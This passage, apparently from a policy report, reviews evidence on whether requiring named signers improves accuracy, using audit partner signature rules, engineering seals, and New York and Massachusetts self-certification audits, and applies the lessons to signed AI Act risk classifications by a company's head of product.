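Britain took a different approach with its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and later to most other financial firms. Under the regime, "certification" means that a firm confirms each year that certain employees are fit for their jobs, not that a person vouches for a document. The rules for senior managers are closer to sign-off. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can discipline a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

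The official evaluations rely mostly on surveys and interviews. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, reported that a large majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. These were opinions that firms gave to their own supervisor. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, interviewed people at banks for its *Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). Senior managers said they were clear about their responsibilities, but firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Neither evaluation compared rates of error or misconduct at firms under the regime with those at similar firms outside it.

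One enforcement case shows what "reasonable steps" can mean for someone who relies on other people's assurances. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough evidence that its main supplier was ready. The regulator could not fine him for the failed migration alone and also had to examine what he had asked for, and when. A head of product under such a rule would need to keep a record of her questions about the ranking tool and the answers she received.

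## Before-and-after studies of audit partner names and signatures

Sarbanes-Oxley changed too much at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the executives' signatures. Reforms of the audit report come closer to isolating the effect of naming an individual. Audit firms already signed these reports in the firm's name and were liable for them when several countries began requiring the engagement partner's name or signature as well. If audits improved afterwards and nothing else had changed, the new requirement would be the likely reason.

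An engagement partner is in a similar position to someone who signs an AI classification. Junior staff do most of the work, and the client wants a clean report, much as the hiring-software company wants its tool to be exempt. But the partner has professional training and doesn't work for the company being audited. The head of product has neither advantage, so she might find it harder to respond to a signature rule by doing better work.

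### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose a country starts to require signatures on AI risk classifications just after the European Commission publishes its final guidelines, and the share of wrong classifications falls from 20% to 14% (invented figures). The guidelines may have caused the entire fall. A neighbouring country gets the same guidelines but has no signature rule, so researchers can use it to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

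| | Wrong before | Wrong after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new signature rule | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Country without it | 18% | 14% | −4 points |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −2 points |

This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes only two of the six points to the signature. The neighbour's lower starting level does not affect the result, because the method compares only changes. A country that had required signatures for years could also serve as the comparison, since its rule did not change either.

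The method assumes that both countries would have changed by the same amount if the rule had not been introduced. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened without the rule. If a court in the neighbouring country clarified a vague term that year, errors there would fall, and the signature would look less useful than it was.

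### What researchers count instead of errors

In the plainest sense, an auditor is wrong if they approve accounts that contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to readers. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that researchers should define audit quality as this kind of accuracy and measure it mainly by how often companies later restate their accounts. They find that material restatements in the United States have been rare since 2007, compared with the 5% error rate that auditors often use as a rule of thumb.

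Doxey and colleagues also discuss a common objection. An auditor who approves accounts without doing any work is usually right, as is one who approves them after a thorough audit, because few accounts contain material misstatements. Doxey and colleagues reply that the idle auditor would miss any misstatement and is therefore unreliable over time. In the terms used for AI classifications, the idle auditor has high overall accuracy but a miss rate of 100%.

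Restatements also include only the errors that somebody finds. The chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, has called a 46% deficiency rate found in its inspections "unacceptably high". Either many deficient audits are of accounts that were correct anyway, or many errors are never found.

Rare errors are also hard to study. Suppose 3% of 3,000 companies publish materially false accounts each year, and naming the partner cuts that by a fifth, from 90 companies to 72. A study that compared the two years as separate samples would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, which is called its statistical power. When power is low, finding no effect is only weak evidence that there is none.

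Researchers therefore rely on proxies, measurable signs that tend to accompany good or bad audits. The most common is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash, such as unpaid customer bills. Researchers predict each company's accruals from data such as its sales growth, equipment and profitability. They treat the gap between the predicted and reported figures as a sign that managers may have adjusted the accounts. If a company's predicted accruals are 3% of its assets and it reports 8%, its abnormal accruals are 5% of assets, or 0.05.

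Abnormal accruals tend to be higher at companies that commit fraud. But a company can also have them because its business is unusual, and a company that commits fraud can keep its accruals close to the predicted level. An equivalent test for AI would use a company's industry and products to predict what share of its systems should be high-risk, then measure how far the share it labels high-risk is from that prediction. A smaller gap would be encouraging, but the researchers would not have checked whether any individual system was classified correctly.

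Other proxies count auditors' warnings, such as qualified reports, in which an auditor approves the accounts with stated exceptions. More warnings could mean that auditors are finding more problems or have become more defensive. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know which accounts deserved a warning.

### Signatures in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain required engagement partners to sign audit reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Meeting a threshold can be a sign that managers have stretched the figures to reach it. Auditors issued more qualified reports, reported profits became more informative to investors, and audit fees rose.

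They also compared British companies with matched American companies and with companies in other European countries, and the results still generally suggested better audits. In one comparison, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 more at the British companies than at the others. This is the most favourable evidence for personal signatures from real audits, and several measures improved together. But the rise in qualified reports could reflect the defensive labelling that critics predicted as well as the more careful work that supporters predicted.

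The signature rule's effect is also hard to isolate because the rule began during the financial crisis, as part of a Companies Act that brought in other requirements. Comparing Britain with other countries controls for the crisis only if it affected them in the same way, and can't control for other British reforms that took effect at the same time.

Financial analysts may have benefited from the British rule too. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. Relative to those companies, British ones attracted more analysts after the rule, and the analysts' forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another. Another paper, by Min Liu (2017) in *International Business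 Research*, covered a longer period, from 2004 to 2014, and also found smaller forecast errors. More accurate forecasts suggest that accounts had become more useful, although profits are also easier to predict when managers smooth them.

Dutch audit partners had no tradition of personally signing audit reports before the European Union required it. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and compared the Netherlands with Britain, which did not adopt the rule at the same time. They detected no substantial change in several measures of audit quality, however they selected the companies.

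They also tested their statistical power and concluded that an effect large enough to matter economically was unlikely, so their result is more informative than an ordinary failure to find a difference. It does not exclude a small effect, or one their measures could not detect. Still, Dutch partners began personally signing audit reports, as British partners later did, and the same kind of improvement did not follow.

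### America's name without a signature

The American audit regulator first asked for comments in 2009 on a rule requiring partners to sign audit reports. It expected a signature to make partners feel more accountable and to show the public who was responsible. Investor groups agreed. The large accounting firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect and faced internal checks and official inspections. They warned that personal legal risk would lead partners to order unnecessary work, which would raise costs without improving audits.

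After six years of argument, the regulator settled on Rule 3211, which one of its board members called a "compromise". Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the engagement partner on a separate document, Form AP, normally within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The audit report still carries only the firm's signature. According to the board's Federal Register notice, Form AP needs a typed signature, but any authorised partner or officer of the firm can provide it, and that person certifies only that the form is accurate. Studies of the rule can therefore test the effect of identifying partners publicly without requiring their personal signature.

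Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification*, studied the rule's first five months. They first compared companies with themselves a year earlier (2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure), then added two American comparison groups.

One comparison group was large companies that had already identified their audit partners at annual shareholder meetings and kept the recordings or transcripts online. The team found 167 such companies for the 2016 meetings. If being publicly identifiable improves audits, the rule should have made less difference to these partners than to those who were previously anonymous. The other group was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. These companies had faced similar economic conditions, but their partners did not yet have to be named.

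| Measure | Same companies, one year earlier | Compared with companies that had already named partners | Compared with companies that reported just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Lower (better) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Estimated likelihood of a misstatement | Lower (better) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Apparently wrong opinions on internal controls | Higher (worse) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
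| Audit fees | Higher | About 4% higher | No significant difference |

The before-and-after comparison suggests that two measures of quality improved and one got worse. None of these changes was clearly larger than the change in either comparison group, so the naming rule is not a convincing explanation for them.

Cunningham and colleagues tested nine quality measures in all, including how often companies just met analysts' forecasts and how often they wrote down the value of their assets. They found no significant effect on eight of them. On the ninth, companies newly subject to the rule began to include bad news in their profits faster relative to good news, which resembles the caution that followed Sarbanes-Oxley.

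One positive result in nine is weak evidence. If naming partners had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The positive result appeared against both comparison groups, but accounting researchers disagree about whether this measure works.

The team could not use restatements, because on average more than two years pass between the start of a misstated period and the announcement of the correction. For each measure without a significant result, the team's 95% confidence interval excluded effects larger than a third of a standard deviation. For abnormal accruals, in the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The fall of 0.041 found in Britain is well outside that range. But the intervals don't rule out a modest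 benefit, such as one the size of the average effect of honesty oaths.

Averages could also hide an effect on difficult audits. Abnormal accruals fell more at clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a named partner has more to fear. This result needs confirmation because the team ran many such tests and other quality measures did not consistently show the same pattern.

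The evidence on fees is also mixed. A 4% rise in fees might mean that named partners did more work, as Carcello and Santore's model predicts. But fees did not rise significantly compared with the companies that reported just before the rule, or with a third group of British companies.

### Why other American studies found better audits

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, compared companies with their own results a year earlier. They reported that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the rule's first year, and that auditors finished their reports sooner. Cunningham and colleagues found much the same when they made that comparison, but the gains in quality were no longer significant once they added other companies. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about whether the rule caused the changes seen in 2017.

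Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, found lower abnormal accruals and more reports of weak internal controls where partners' names were public. But their data come from 2013 to 2016, before the rule applied, and the companies had chosen to disclose the names. Those companies may also have kept better accounts or hired better auditors, which could explain the results. A study of AI companies that volunteered for signed classifications would have the same problem.

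John and Liu (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?*, followed companies for up to three years before and after the rule. They conclude that it probably improved audits, but their comparison with British companies does not support this. British partners had been signing since 2009, so nothing changed for them in 2017. Relative to British companies, abnormal accruals at American companies fell by 0.005 over the one-year window and 0.004 over the three-year one, but neither difference was significant. Total fees did not rise significantly more in America either.

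The favourable conclusion is based on changes within the United States. Audit fees rose by about 4% over the one-year window and 8% over the three-year window. Over the longer window, companies also spent a slightly larger share of their payments to audit firms on audits instead of other services, which John and Liu take as a sign that auditors had become more independent. There was no comparison group, so something other than the rule may have caused these changes.

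Restatements rose from 5.2% of companies in the year before the rule to 6.3% in the year after. John and Liu suggest that auditors had become more independent and were reporting more of the errors they found. This is possible, because a restatement reflects badly on whoever approved the original accounts but may reflect well on whoever found the mistake. However, John and Liu would also have accepted a fall in restatements as a sign that auditors were avoiding failures, so the rise is weak evidence that audits improved.

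Abbott and co-authors found that auditors became less likely to issue a going-concern warning, a statement that a company may not survive. This goes against the prediction of defensive labelling, because such a warning is probably the closest thing in auditing to a high-risk label, and a frightened partner should issue more of them. However, a new accounting standard on how managers disclose doubts about survival took effect at around the same time, so Cunningham and colleagues left these warnings out of their study.

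### Canada's three formats and Taiwan's two signatures

Canada is a better test than most because it introduced partner identification in stages and in different forms. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to print the engagement partner's permit number in their reports. Later, auditors of Canadian companies also listed in the United States had to name the partner on Form AP. A third rule required auditors of companies listed only in Canada to name the partner in the audit report.

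*Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) compared Canadian companies subject to each rule with Canadian companies not yet subject to it. Both groups worked under much the same regulations and economic conditions, so the study avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. The researchers tested the short-term effect of each format and the long-term effect of permit numbers, using eight measures of quality each time. The study period was long enough for the measures to include later restatements.

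Only 3 of the 32 results were significant, all showing better quality. Chance alone would produce one or two at the 5% level, though the 32 results are not independent. Bédard and colleagues conclude that identification had no widespread effect. Their study makes it less likely that the American results were disappointing only because researchers looked too soon or because the name was on a separate form. It does not show what effect a handwritten signature would have had, because none of the three formats depended on one.

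Unlike most countries, Taiwan has required two partners to sign each audit report since 1983. Lin and Duh, in *The Effect of the Dual-Signature Requirement on Audit Quality*, give several reasons why a second signature could improve audit quality. Two partners together have more to lose, may notice different things and can consult each other, and a client would find it harder to collude with both. These benefits depend on both partners examining the accounts, but the incentive models showed that each may leave that work to the other.

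Lin and Duh treat a higher probability of a modified opinion (anything other than a clean one) as a sign of higher quality. By that standard, two partners who modified every opinion out of fear would score better than two who judged every client correctly. An AI company that made both its lawyer and its head of product sign risk classifications could have the same problem if it measured success by the number of high-risk labels.

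### What happened to partners before and after their names were public

Before 2017, outsiders often did not know which partner had led an American audit, though the audit firm did. In *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied whether firms disciplined their partners during that period. After a company restated its accounts, its audit firm tended to replace the partner both at that company and at the partner's other clients. The other clients may not have known about the restatement, so the firms were probably acting on their own information.

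Audit firms with poor systems for controlling partner quality kept weak partners in place, especially those who could bring in large fees, and when they did replace one, the new partner was no better. Aobdia and Petacchi conclude that naming partners publicly may be necessary where a firm's own discipline fails. This could help explain why studies find little average effect. Naming adds little at a firm that already removes weak partners, and if most firms do so, an improvement at the others would barely change the average.

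Some practitioners thought partners already felt responsible enough. In Frost (2019), *Tracking "Bad Actor" Audit Engagement Partners*, a press report, Cunningham recalls a partner at one of the four largest firms who did not expect the rule to change how he worked. "When I sign the [firm's] name, my hand is almost shaking," the partner said. This is only one account, and partners have an interest in saying they already feel responsible, but it suggests that people can feel accountable for a signature that isn't in their own name.

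Investors do seem to use the published names. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson (2024), in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, studied the share prices of a partner's other clients when one client announced a restatement. Those clients' shares did worse than those of other companies affected by the restatement, by an average of 0.86 percentage points, and the reaction was stronger when the restatement was more severe. Early studies had found little reaction to the names themselves, perhaps because investors learn little from a name until the partner has a record. If companies come to avoid partners with bad records, audits could improve too slowly for a study of the rule's first year to detect.

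However, public blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. In *Which Engagement Partner Pays the Price for Misstatements?*, Arguello (2025) separated partners who had audited the misstated accounts from partners who were linked to the restatement but had not audited those accounts. Both groups did worse afterwards across all their clients, mainly at the six largest audit firms. A partner who takes over a client and finds a predecessor's mistake may therefore be worse off for reporting it.

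The hiring-software company's next head of product could face the same choice. If she discovers that her predecessor wrongly signed off on the job-description tool as exempt, correcting the risk level would attach her name to the error. A company or regulator that wants her to report it would have to record who made the error separately from who found it.

### Existing oversight, lawsuits and the act of signing

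Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak American results. One is that inspections and the threat of lawsuits already made partners so accountable that publishing their names could add little. This fits the evidence from Britain, where the signature rule seems to have worked and the law does not allow the class-action lawsuits that American auditors fear. It also fits Aobdia and Petacchi's findings, since publishing names should matter most where other discipline is weak.

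Bédard and colleagues chose Canada partly because its oversight is less strict than America's, which should have left more room for audits to improve, but they found little improvement. This counts against the explanation that American audits improved little because oversight was already strict. Canadian oversight may also have been strict enough to leave little room for improvement, or British audits may have improved for reasons unrelated to the signature.

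The other explanation is that Form AP removes the psychological effect of signing. The laboratory audit market described earlier gives this some support, because a signature reduced misreporting even when the name was already public. British partners also signed, but so did Dutch partners, whose audits did not change measurably. Signing may help under some conditions, but the studies of real audits do not identify those conditions. None compares partners who sign with partners who are only named under otherwise identical rules.

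Naming partners may not make them more cautious. Dao and colleagues cite work by Cianci and co-authors in which audit partners made more aggressive judgments about write-downs, the reductions companies make when an asset has lost value, after a rule required their name or signature. That fits the regulator's worry that some partners would protect their names by avoiding disputes with clients. A signer's willingness to give a warning may depend on whether they fear the regulator's disapproval more than the client's.

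## Engineering seals: accident investigations and re-inspection of sealed work

Audit partners held professional licences both before and after regulators published their names, so studies of those rules can't show what a licence contributes. In American engineering, only some plans need a licensed engineer's seal. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, which she puts on finished drawings along with her signature. If AI classification worked this way, the head of product at the hiring-software company could not sign for the ranking tool until a public body had tested whether she knew how to classify it.

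### What a seal adds to a signature

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport and pipeline accidents. The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018) describes the usual route to a seal. An engineer earns an accredited four-year degree, passes an exam on fundamentals, works for four years under a licensed engineer, and passes a second exam on professional practice. The details differ by state. An engineer who seals plans takes responsibility for their accuracy and completeness.

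State laws generally allow an engineer to seal only work that she did herself or that others did under her direct control and supervision, a standard known as "responsible charge". Sealing a stranger's finished drawings for a fee, known as plan stamping, is misconduct even if the drawings are correct. A licensing board can therefore punish an engineer who signs without supervising the work, even if nothing has failed. In the incentive models, by contrast, a signer who did not read the file risked a penalty only if someone discovered an error.

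An engineer must also refuse to seal plans that do not meet the applicable standards. If she breaks these rules, the board can suspend or revoke her licence, which she also needs for her next job. A head of product who loses her job over a bad classification, by contrast, can take a similar job elsewhere.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. NIST's *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* lists 113 deaths and 186 injuries, while later records list 114 deaths. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, investigated and concluded that the most probable cause was weak connections between the walkways' steel beams and the rods that held them up.

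In the original design, the second-floor and fourth-floor walkways hung from the same long rods. Each walkway's beams rested on their own nuts, so a fourth-floor connection carried only the fourth-floor walkway's load, *P*. The steel fabricator then replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam and held up the second-floor walkway. The fourth-floor connection now carried about 2*P*. The rod at the ceiling carried 2*P* in both designs, so someone who checked only that rod would have missed the increased load on the connection.

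The original connection was also too weak to meet the building code, according to a summary by BTW Media, so the fabricator's change made an existing error worse. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* explains why nobody calculated the connection properly. The draughtsman who prepared the fabricator's working drawings assumed that the engineers had designed it, because nothing on the drawings asked for a design check. The engineers conditionally approved the two-rod idea and postponed their final review pending a formal request from the fabricator, which never came.

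The engineering firm had another chance to catch the error when it received the fabricator's drawings. According to the timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the firm received 42 drawings on 16 February 1979 and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. Part of the lobby roof fell during construction that October, but the inspectors who investigated had no duty to check anything else.

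Federal investigators explained why the steel failed, while Missouri's licensing case dealt with the seal. The project engineer had never reviewed the fabricator's drawings, though his firm's policy required it. The court upheld a finding of gross negligence against the engineer of record because he had not made sure that the design was sound "prior to impressing thereupon his seal", according to the ruling quoted in STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*. He remained responsible for this even when he delegated tasks to others. Both engineers lost their Missouri licences.

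The seal did not prevent the disaster, but it made accountability easier to assign afterwards. The case also shows how a signature can become out of date. An AI product can change after someone signs its classification, for example when the job-description tool starts to choose the qualifications itself. The signer's duty would have to cover such changes, and somebody would have to tell her about them.

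### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

No engineer had sealed the plans for the pipe work that caused the gas explosions of 13 September 2018 in Massachusetts. The utility Columbia Gas was replacing old cast-iron pipes in its low-pressure network. Pressure regulators reduced the incoming gas from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound. They measured the pressure in the network through small sensing lines and let in more gas when it fell. At the work site, these lines were still attached to an old pipe. When workers disconnected that pipe, its pressure dropped, so the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, killed one person and put at least 21 in hospital.

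The field engineer who drew up the plans had no professional licence, and neither Massachusetts nor the company required one for utility work. He told the NTSB he had not looked at the drawings showing the sensing lines. The department that held those drawings never reviewed his plans, because company checklists let the engineering department choose which other departments to consult, and he thought the job did not affect them. In effect he had misclassified the project, and his mistake removed the review most likely to reveal it. Someone who wrongly marks an AI system "not high-risk" also removes later checks that might have exposed the error.

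The NTSB concluded that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. Two months after the accident, it recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for utilities. It later made the same recommendation to 31 states, according to an NTSB presentation. The engineers' professional society, NSPE, reports that Massachusetts ended its exemption. NSPE has an interest in wider use of the seal and wants other states to follow.

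The NTSB's conclusion is a judgment about what would have happened, and it combines two remedies. A licensed engineer working from the same incomplete drawings might also have missed the lines, while an unlicensed specialist from the other department might have noticed the omission immediately. About four years earlier, the company had also stopped requiring a technician to monitor the pressure during such work. Underground Infrastructure's *Feds Recommend New Requirements After Natural Gas Disaster* (2019) reports that the board, in its final findings, blamed the utility's "inadequate planning, documentation and recordkeeping".

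Accident investigations cannot show how much a seal reduces errors, because they cover only the projects that failed. Suppose 990,000 projects have a seal and 10,000 do not, and that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with a seal and 3 in 10,000 without one. The accident reports would cover 99 failures of sealed work and 3 of unsealed work, even though the seal cut the risk by two thirds.

Researchers could use Massachusetts's change of law for a difference-in-differences study of gas accidents, but large explosions are rare, and utilities elsewhere may also have changed their practices. For example, a spokesperson for a Vermont gas company told NSPE's magazine that the company would follow the NTSB's recommendations, although they did not then apply to Vermont.

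### New York's self-certified building plans

Re-inspection avoids this problem, because auditors can check sealed documents that nobody has complained about and count how many are wrong. New York City has done such audits for more than two decades. Since 1995, it has let licensed engineers and architects certify that their own plans follow the building and zoning rules, so owners can get permits without a full examination by the city. Guidance from the New York City Department of Buildings (2025) also requires the owner's signature, and the department checks the zoning of new buildings and enlargements before it accepts an application.

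The best early evidence comes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003). The Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, randomly sampled 73 applications, spread across the boroughs in proportion to how many each received. His auditors found errors in 49 applications, including serious errors in 21. One architect had not shown whether a building had two exits.

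Two later reports by the New York City Comptroller reviewed the department's own audits. *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings's Audit of Professionally Certified Building* (2011) found that the department had randomly selected 10,094 applications in a year but audited only 5,543. *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings' Controls over the Processing* (2016) examined 79 completed audits, 50 chosen at random and 29 by judgment.

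| Period and auditor | Applications audited | Any problem | Serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001, city department | A fifth of all applications, mostly not chosen at random | 59% | About 18% |
| Fiscal 2001, Comptroller | 73, chosen at random within boroughs | 67% | 29% |
| Fiscal 2010, city department | About 55% of a random selection | Not reported | 20% (threat to revoke the permit) |
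| July 2014 to November 2015, city department | 79 audits, partly hand-picked | 68% | 38% (threat to revoke, or order to stop work) |

The rows do not form a trend, because the auditors selected applications and defined "serious" differently. Selection can greatly change the result. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the city had objected to 727 of 869 self-certified plans (84%), but did not explain how the city selected them.

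The high error rates partly reflect how many separate items a building application contains. If an application had 100 items and the engineer got each right 99% of the time, independently, about 63% of applications would contain at least one error. An AI classification involves fewer questions, so its error rate could be much lower with equally careful signers. Some errors were also minor, such as an unrealistic cost estimate and an unreadable flood map in the 2016 report. Serious errors are harder to excuse, and more than a quarter of applications in the random sample had at least one, although a licensed professional had certified every application.

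City examiners disagreed about which errors were serious. In 2001, examiners in Queens treated missing building plans as serious and fire-rating errors as minor, while one on Staten Island did the reverse. In 14 of the 25 sampled applications that the department's auditors had already checked, the Comptroller's team found problems that the auditors had missed. A second review by an official is therefore an imperfect standard of accuracy, even in a field with a detailed code.

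Recent failure rates are much lower, but they are not comparable with the older figures. The New York City Department of Buildings reports that self-certified jobs failed 6.4% of audits after approval in fiscal 2021, 2.3% in fiscal 2025 and 2.2% in the first four months of fiscal 2026. The department does not define "failed" in these reports, and it has suspended its regular programme audits until it has new software, leaving mainly zoning audits and special audits.

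Part of any real improvement may have come from a better form. The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022), a property-news article, describes how professionals used to leave important details blank and say it was an oversight if the city noticed. The department's new online system rejects applications with blank sections and offers only the options that suit the type of project. An AI classification form could likewise reject "not high-risk" until someone had stated which exemption applied and what customers do with the output.

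Penalties for bad certifications have been uncommon and sometimes hard to enforce. Only 23 people lost the right to self-certify between 1995 and early 2003, and one professional who filed more than 15% of the Bronx's applications in a year was never audited. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Enforcement Action Bulletin* (2025) describes an engineer who gave up self-certification and the right to sign final inspections after auditors found major violations in six of his applications. He then signed off on 40 final inspections.

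None of the Comptroller's reports gives an error rate for plans that city examiners reviewed in full. Comparing that rate with the rate for self-certified plans would test the value of official review, not of the seal, because licensed professionals prepare both kinds of plan. Official review can also miss errors. After an apartment building in the Bronx partly collapsed in 2023, the city found that an engineer had misidentified a structural column in plans he had certified himself. In the hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans* (2024), officials acknowledged that a full plan examination would not have caught the error. Examiners look mainly at zoning, fire safety and exits, and finding the error would have required checking the drawings against the building itself. A reviewer who reads only the paperwork for an AI system could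 miss a false description in the same way.

### Façade inspectors who choose the higher label

New York also requires engineers and architects to sign risk labels, which resembles AI classification more than certifying plans does. Every five years, an inspector must examine the outside walls of each building taller than six storeys and classify them as safe, safe with a repair programme, or unsafe. The owner of a building labelled unsafe must protect pedestrians, usually with a covered scaffold over the pavement, and may find it harder to get loans and insurance because of the label.

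The City of New York's *FISP Recommendations Report* (2025) presents a review of the programme that the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti did for the city. The city surveyed all 484 approved inspectors, and 245 replied. The rules define an unsafe condition partly as one that needs repair within a year, but 31% of respondents said they sometimes chose "unsafe" when they believed the repair could wait longer. Similarly, 43% said they sometimes chose the middle label for walls they thought would not need repair within five years.

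This is direct evidence that licensed signers overclassify. The report partly attributes their growing caution to worries about liability. That fits the critics' prediction, since the inspector may be held liable for a falling brick while the owner pays for the scaffold. But some inspectors also doubted that the city would accept the lower label, and others wanted to make owners fix small defects, such as worn mortar, before water got in and caused worse damage. The survey asked whether inspectors *ever* overclassified, so it does not show how many labels were too high.

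The share of reports with an unsafe label rose from 1% to 2%, 6% and then 15% over four inspection cycles, the last of which ended in 2024. Fear of liability cannot explain the whole increase, because the city also changed its rules during the last cycle. It began to classify defects left unrepaired since the previous inspection as unsafe automatically, and it required more close-up examinations. According to the report, there is no control group, so nobody knows how the same buildings would have fared without the programme.

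Owners push in the other direction. Inspectors told the researchers that some owners look for the cheapest professional, and that owners about to sell press for less repair work than the rules require. Some signers may therefore choose high labels out of caution while others choose low ones to please clients, and the overall share of unsafe labels would not reveal either error.

### Massachusetts site professionals

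In Massachusetts, private licensed site professionals oversee the clean-up of contaminated land. They work for the landowner and sign opinions on matters including the site's tier, which is based on its risk and complexity. The state's environmental agency, MassDEP, directly manages only Tier 1 sites, according to the interstate water-pollution commission NEIWPCC (2025). A professional who puts a site in a lower tier therefore also reduces official supervision, much as the AI Act's exemption does for a provider. State law requires MassDEP to audit 20% of the sites that pay a fee.

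The professionals' own association, LSPA, reviewed 368 audit notices from fiscal 2011 and found that 131 (36%) cited violations (*Lessons from the FY 2011 NOAFs*, 2014). These sites were not a random sample, because MassDEP screens the paperwork of nearly every site that files for closure, then inspects up to 22% of them, chosen partly because something in the file looks wrong. If 22% of sites were inspected, 36% of those had violations and no other site did, the overall rate would be about 8%. The true rate could be well above that, because screening will not catch every problem.

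Audits grouped by narrower issues show higher violation rates. In Trapp (2021), *31 Out of 32 Risk Characterization-Related NOAFs Received NONs*, all but one of the audit notices from two years that concerned the assessment of a site's risk cited violations. In McTiernan, *Findings from Review of Fiscal Year 2019 NOAFs Related to Downgradient Property*, all four audited claims that pollution had come from a neighbour's land broke the rules, as had all four the year before. Both counts cover only notices that raised a particular issue, so they are weak evidence of how often professionals misjudge risk in general.

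The worst overall figure comes from *State Audits Find Three-Fourths of Toxic Clean-Ups Deficient*, an undated press release from PEER, an advocacy group that opposes leaving this work to private firms. PEER reported that three in four audited clean-ups failed and that the state invalidated nearly one in ten. Even if both figures are right, the state did not have to throw out the professional's opinion in most of the failed cases.

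Few errors led to severe penalties. According to a MassDEP presentation (2012), about 500 professionals handled some 1,500 new sites a year. In fiscal 2012, there were 21 cases of higher-level enforcement, and the agency referred one or two professionals to their licensing board, the LSP Board. The board can impose serious penalties. In February 2026, it suspended a licence for 18 months after a complaint that the professional had failed to recognise an imminent hazard in a home and had made misleading statements. The professional accepted the suspension without admitting a violation.

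These audit figures cover many kinds of violation and do not show how often a site was in the wrong tier. They also include no comparison with clean-ups that state employees supervised, or with unsigned opinions. The New York audits have the same limitation. Both sets of audits show that errors remain common in work that licensed professionals have signed, but neither isolates the seal's effect on accuracy.

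### How far the comparison reaches AI

A competent engineer could calculate whether the Hyatt connection was strong enough by comparing the load with what the steel could hold, but no such calculation can show whether an AI tool "materially" changes a hiring decision. Façade labels are a better guide to AI classification because they also depend on a prediction, and Thornton Tomasetti's report concludes that nobody can predict exactly when a defect will fail. Inspectors and the city disagreed over how to label particular cracks, even though the façade programme is 45 years old. People who classify AI systems have only recent rules and draft guidelines, so they will probably disagree more.

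AI classification also has no licensed profession, and creating one would mean designing an exam that covered both the law and the technology. New York's experience suggests that even a general licence may not be enough. In 2003 the Comptroller recommended that professionals pass a test on the city's own building rules before certifying plans, but the New York City Department of Buildings rejected this as legally and practically unworkable. The city does approve façade inspectors separately from their state licence, and had 501 of them when the department's *Qualified Exterior Wall Inspectors (QEWI), Qualified Retaining Wall Inspectors (QRWI)* (2026) proposed a registration scheme.

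A rule based on responsible charge could work without requiring signers to hold a licence. It would bar the head of product from signing a finished form unless she had directed the classification from the start, decided what the team needed to find out, and had the power to change the result. Compliance would be easier to check than accuracy, because emails and meeting records would show when she became involved. The rule would limit how many systems one person could sign for, so a company with hundreds of AI tools would need many signers or a much slower process.

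The duty to refuse would be harder to copy. An engineer whose client wants a seal on a bad design can reply that she would lose her licence, and any other engineer the client approached would face the same risk. A product manager who refuses to sign an AI risk classification has no such protection, and her employer can ask someone more willing to sign it.

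## Signed labels outside AI: secrecy markings and suspicious-transaction reports

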